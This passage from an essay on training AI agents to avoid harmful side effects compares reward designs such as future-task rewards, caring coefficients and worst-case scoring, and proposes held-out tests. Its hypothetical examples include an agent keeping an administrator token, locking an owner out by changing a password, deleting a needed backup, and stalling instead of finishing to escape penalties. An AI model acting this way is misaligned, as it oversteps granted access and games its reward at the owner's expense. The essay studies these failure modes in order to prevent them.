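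A poor choice of tasks can also do harm. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues warn in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others* that an agent with the wrong distribution of tasks may cause more side effects while trying to help. Tasks that a model writes for each machine look like the best starting point, because they change with what is on the machine. Records could then show how people word their requests, and feedback could set the tasks' weights.

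### How complete does the list have to be?

The SafeLife experiments are the best evidence that a list of follow-up tasks can have gaps and still work, because a penalty based on one arbitrary goal reduced damage on all four tasks. Turner and colleagues also varied the setup on one of those tasks. With the standard settings, the agent earned 98% of the ordinary agent's reward and caused just over half as many side effects. When every episode took place on a new level, agents trained with even the worst version of the penalty caused fewer side effects than agents trained without it.

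Agents with four or eight arbitrary goals did worse than agents with one. This surprised the researchers, because they had needed about five goals in a small gridworld in their earlier work, and they had no firm explanation for it.

A theorem in the same paper helps to show what an arbitrary goal can and can't do. If an agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, then for any goal with rewards between 0 and 1, the best return it can obtain differs between the two states by at most

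(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

With γ at 0.99 and k at 2, this is 1.99 out of a possible 100, so a change the agent can easily undo has little effect on any goal. The theorem doesn't imply that a permanent change affects every goal, and SafeLife works only if most damage happens to affect the goal the researchers picked.

That is likely in SafeLife, where the goal is a number computed from a picture of the level. Destroying a pattern changes the picture, and the damage can spread as neighboring cells live or die. Files are much more independent. Deleting a photograph doesn't make a database harder to restore, so a goal about the database doesn't protect the photograph. A deployment key is a few hundred bytes, so deleting it would barely change a summary of the disk, and it is valuable only because a server elsewhere accepts it. An arbitrary goal might still discourage wiping a whole disk, since that makes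 almost every job harder. For single files and credentials, it seems safer to assume that each kind needs its own follow-up task.

### The mean, the worst case and losses only

Once there is a list, the trainers have to combine its scores into one number. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in *Be Considerate*. In their setup, the agent first finishes its own task, and then others act in the same environment. A value function V gives the return that somebody could expect from each state, and P(V) is the probability that V is the right one. The agent's reward for an action that leads to state s′ is

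α₁·r₁ if the task continues

α₁·r₁ + γ·α₂·F(s′) if the task ends in s′

Here r₁ is the ordinary reward. The paper calls α₁ and α₂ caring coefficients, and when α₁ is 1, α₂ does the same work as β. There are three versions of F, with s₀ as the starting state:

- mean: F(s′) = Σ P(V)·V(s′)
- worst case: F(s′) = the lowest V(s′) among all V with P(V) above 0
- losses only: F(s′) = Σ P(V)·min(V(s′), V(s₀)).

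With no discounting, the future-task reward is a special case of the mean in which every V belongs to the agent itself.

The three lead to different choices in a small gridworld where six agents, each with its own door, take turns playing with a doll, and the first decides where to leave it. With the mean, the best place is close to most of the doors. With the worst case, the best place is the one that makes the longest walk as short as possible. If only losses count, the first agent leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would lengthen another agent's walk.

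The choice matters most for something people need rarely but badly. Suppose the list for the 10 GB disk has 300 equally likely jobs. One needs the backup, one needs the logs, and the other 298 are possible whatever the agent does. The table gives the total reward with β = 0.3. In the severity row, losing the backup job counts 100 times as much as losing any other job.

| Rule | Plan A: delete the backup | Plan B: delete the cache and the logs | Plan C: delete the cache, compress the logs |
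|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | **1.279** | 1.259 | 1.240 |
| Mean weighted by severity | 1.205 | **1.259** | 1.240 |
| Worst case | 0.980 | 0.960 | **1.240** |

If the reward averages the scores on follow-up tasks, the agent deletes the backup, because the one job in 300 that needs it adds only 0.001 to the reward. If the tasks are weighted by severity, the agent keeps the backup but deletes the logs, because nobody gave the logs a high weight. If the reward is the worst score on any follow-up task, the agent keeps both.

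However, the worst case has a serious weakness, because once one job on the list is impossible, F is 0 and further damage doesn't lower it. If the agent must erase a customer's records and one of the 300 jobs needs them, Plan A ranks first again, as it did under the reversibility reward. To prevent this, the trainers would have to remove every job that the current task legitimately rules out.

Scoring by the worst case also requires a reliable score for every job on the list. If an agent attempts ten jobs and succeeds at each 80% of the time, it passes all ten only 11% of the time, even when the disk is intact. If the trainers save computation by sampling four of the 300 jobs, only about one sample in 75 will include the job that needs the backup. The worst case is therefore practical only with scripts that can test every job every time.

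Severity weights tolerate noise better, but they have to be supplied, which could be done through feedback or by a model that rates how bad each loss would be. Overman and Bayati's penalty could use either source because it accepts any scoring function in place of learned values. It also adjusts its strength during use to limit how often the agent breaks the rules.

The two rewards could also be ranked instead of added. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a method by Saisubramanian and colleagues that puts the assigned task first, then reduces side effects as far as it can without giving up more than a fixed amount of the task's return, called slack. With a slack of 0.05 on the 10 GB disk, all three plans qualify because their returns are close enough to the best, 0.98, and the method chooses Plan C because it keeps the most jobs possible. It would choose Plan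 C even if the backup job were one in a million, since it never weighs that job against a command. The paper's own method reverses the order, so its agent can pursue its own objective only within a limit on harm to others. Either order would need accurate scores, because noise could easily hide the loss of a single job.

The mean also rewards unrequested help. In a kitchen experiment in the 2022 version of *Be Considerate*, the agent turned on an oven it wasn't using, which saved the next cook two steps. This is helpful if somebody is about to bake but wasteful otherwise. Counting only losses removes the reward for such help because it gives no credit for improving on the starting state. It can still miss harm when a single V covers several of a person's jobs, because the agent can offset damage to one by speeding up another.

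### The shared key

The main experiments in *Be Considerate* take place in Craft-World, a gridworld based loosely on the game Minecraft. To make a box, an agent has to collect wood and a hammer and take them to a factory, which it can enter only with a key. There is one key and two places to store it. Two agents each have to make a box, one after the other, and each step lowers an agent's reward by 1. The first agent can leave with the key, which makes the second agent's task impossible.

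Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues trained the first agent with 700 different values of α₂, from 0 to 7. At 0, the agent took the key with it when it left. At slightly higher values, it put the key back on its way out, which took little or no extra effort and helped the second agent a lot. At the highest values, it also carried spare wood and a spare hammer to the factory and left the key near the entrance. This extra work outweighed the benefit, so the two agents' average reward fell.

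In another experiment, both agents worked at the same time, and the second followed a fixed routine. The first now received a share, α₂, of the second agent's reward at every step, so holding on to the key also reduced its own reward while it was working.

| α₂ | First agent's return | Second agent's return | What the first agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | leaves with the key |
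| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | returns the key on its way out |
| above 1 | −33 | −25 | lets the other agent use the key first |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's return by 1 and raises the second agent's by 90, so any α₂ above 1/90 is enough to make the first agent return it. If α₂ is above 1, the first agent gives more weight to the second agent's time than to its own and waits, which leaves the total unchanged at −58.

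The shared key was an easy case because the second agent was certain to need it. If only one visitor in 300 needed it, the average benefit of returning it would be 0.3 and α₂ would have to exceed 3.3. An α₂ that high would also make the agent put other people's convenience ahead of its own in everything else.

### Whose ability counts?

The original future-task reward measures what the agent itself could still do. The kitchen experiments show that this can leave other people worse off. In one, cooking leaves traces of peanut. An agent rewarded for its own future ability to cook only wipes the surfaces, so the next cook, who has an allergy, can't use the kitchen. An agent rewarded for the next cook's ability also disinfects. In another, a tall agent rewarded only for its own future ability puts the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter cook takes longer to get it.

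On a computer, agents and people have different permissions and know different things. Suppose an agent has a temporary administrator token for the 10 GB job and should give it up afterwards. If the agent itself will do the three follow-up jobs and one needs the token, revoking it takes a command and loses a third of the future-task reward, so with β at 0.3 the agent earns 0.12 more by keeping it. An agent could also change the database password and record the new one only in its own notes. It could then still do all three jobs, but the owner couldn't do any that involve the database.

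If other people's accounts run the follow-up jobs, the agent gains nothing by keeping the token and loses reward when it locks the owner out. But using the mean score would also reward the agent for widening access, for example by making the deployment key readable by every account so that more people can publish. The losses-only rule removes this incentive because it gives no reward when people who couldn't publish at the start can publish at the end.

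But it doesn't penalize leaks, because an outsider who gains access makes nobody else's job harder. *Be Considerate* suggests an idea that would help: the acting agent could give negative weight to another agent's ability to do something that would lead to a state the acting agent doesn't like. Its example is a deer that could eat the plants in a vegetable garden. A trainer could adapt this to outcomes the company doesn't want by adding a follow-up task in which a simulated stranger tries to publish software using whatever the agent has sent out. The task would count as a success if the stranger failed.

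A reward that counts several people has to weigh them against each other. In one gridworld, five agents need a key to collect a package, but they can enter different rooms. As α₂ rises from 1 to 5 to 25, the first agent leaves the key where two, four and then all five of them can get it. When α₂ is 5, rewarding the mean leaves out the one agent that can enter only the common area. A reward based on how well the worst-off agent does would give that agent more weight. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, also suggest giving more weight to people with lower expected returns without ignoring the rest, or having each group combine its members' interests by a vote.

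Giving one person a high weight can make another worse off. For example, an agent that cares ten times as much about a gardener as about itself accepts a loss of 50 points to fence off the flowerbed, and a third agent then has to walk the long way round.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define a reward entirely in terms of what people can achieve. For each person and each possible goal, C is the discounted probability that the person reaches it, given a model of how people really behave. A backup that its owner couldn't find would therefore count for little. A person's power is

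I = log₂ Σ C²

where the sum covers all the person's possible goals. Somebody who can reliably do any of 300 jobs has 8.23 bits of power and loses only 0.005 bits if one becomes impossible. Somebody with two options loses a whole bit when one disappears. A further formula gives most weight to the people with the least power. This protects people who have few options, but it does almost nothing for the rarely needed backup. The paper is theoretical and leaves the experiments to a companion paper.

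*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* shows that a language model can learn from a measure of another person's control. It trains a coding assistant to write the predictable part of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. In an 18-person study, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. However, the method works on program text and doesn't measure whether the programmer has lost anything they had before.

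### When the agent would rather not finish

If follow-up scores can be negative, an agent may do better by never finishing. Suppose the agent loses 1 point per step, γ is 0.99, and finishing now would leave the next agent with an expected return of −200. With both caring coefficients at 1, the agent loses about 199 points by finishing now, but only 100 by working forever (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …).

Craft-World avoids this problem because it meets the conditions in the proof by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, which include no discounting. The penalties in an endless run then grow without limit, while a run that finishes loses a finite amount.

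Training runs on real machines usually limit the number of commands, so the agent can't work forever. But if the trainers tried the follow-up tasks only after finished attempts, the agent could still avoid them by using up its commands without finishing. A simpler fix is to score each task from 0 to 1, so that the agent can't gain by avoiding the scores. The task with the simulated stranger fits if it scores 1 when the stranger fails, rather than −1 when the stranger succeeds.

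### A test for narrow preservation

However carefully the designers choose their tasks, they need to test whether the agent has learned to preserve only what those tasks check. The test has to use whole kinds of items that no training task needed, not just new examples of familiar kinds, such as new backups on new disks. It should also separate these unfamiliar kinds into two groups.

| Group | On the training machines? | Needed by a training task? | Examples |
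|---|---|---|---|
| Checked | yes | yes | database backups, deployment keys |
| Present but unchecked | yes | no | logs, access rules |
| New | no | no | photographs, email archives |

The second group tests whether training has taught the agent that it can destroy some things without penalty. The third tests whether its caution extends to things it has never encountered. An agent could do well on one and badly on the other, and a single average would hide that difference, which is the most useful result. Each machine should also make destruction tempting, for instance by letting the agent use one fewer command if it deletes a folder of photographs. Otherwise nearly everything would survive and the test would be uninformative.

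*Small agents should know what their tools do* shows why it helps to hold out a whole kind of task from training. It compared several ways of training on examples of bad actions, then tested the models on requests that didn't make clear which contact the user meant. Training had included no tasks of this kind, and none of the models had learned to ask which contact was intended.

The researchers should compare the trained agent with a control agent that starts from the same model and practices the same current tasks for just as long, but with β set to 0. If both agents keep the photographs, that result can't be attributed to the future-task reward. EffectWorld showed that ordinary training can weaken a model's existing caution, so the researchers should test the original model too. If the control agent loses photographs in 20% of runs and the trained agent in 10%, about 200 runs of each give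 an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Held-out follow-up tasks are one way to measure what survived, but a capable agent can sometimes rebuild what is missing, and a weak one can fail on an intact machine. Counting lost items directly avoids both problems. Before each run, a program records every item the researchers have placed on the machine. Afterwards, it searches the whole machine, including archives, and counts an item as lost if no copy remains that its owner can open. A file that has been moved or compressed is therefore not counted as lost unless its owner has been locked out of it. Turner and colleagues also measured damage directly in SafeLife. They compared the green cells at the end of a run with how those cells would have looked if the agent had never been there, and kept this measure out of the agent's reward.

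The count should leave out anything the current task required the agent to delete, and some of the tasks should require permanent deletion. The researchers also have to report how often each agent finished its work, because an agent could avoid losing anything by doing nothing. They can't use the held-out results to choose β or decide when to stop training. If they did, they would be selecting the agent for its performance on those items, and would need new kinds of items for the next test.
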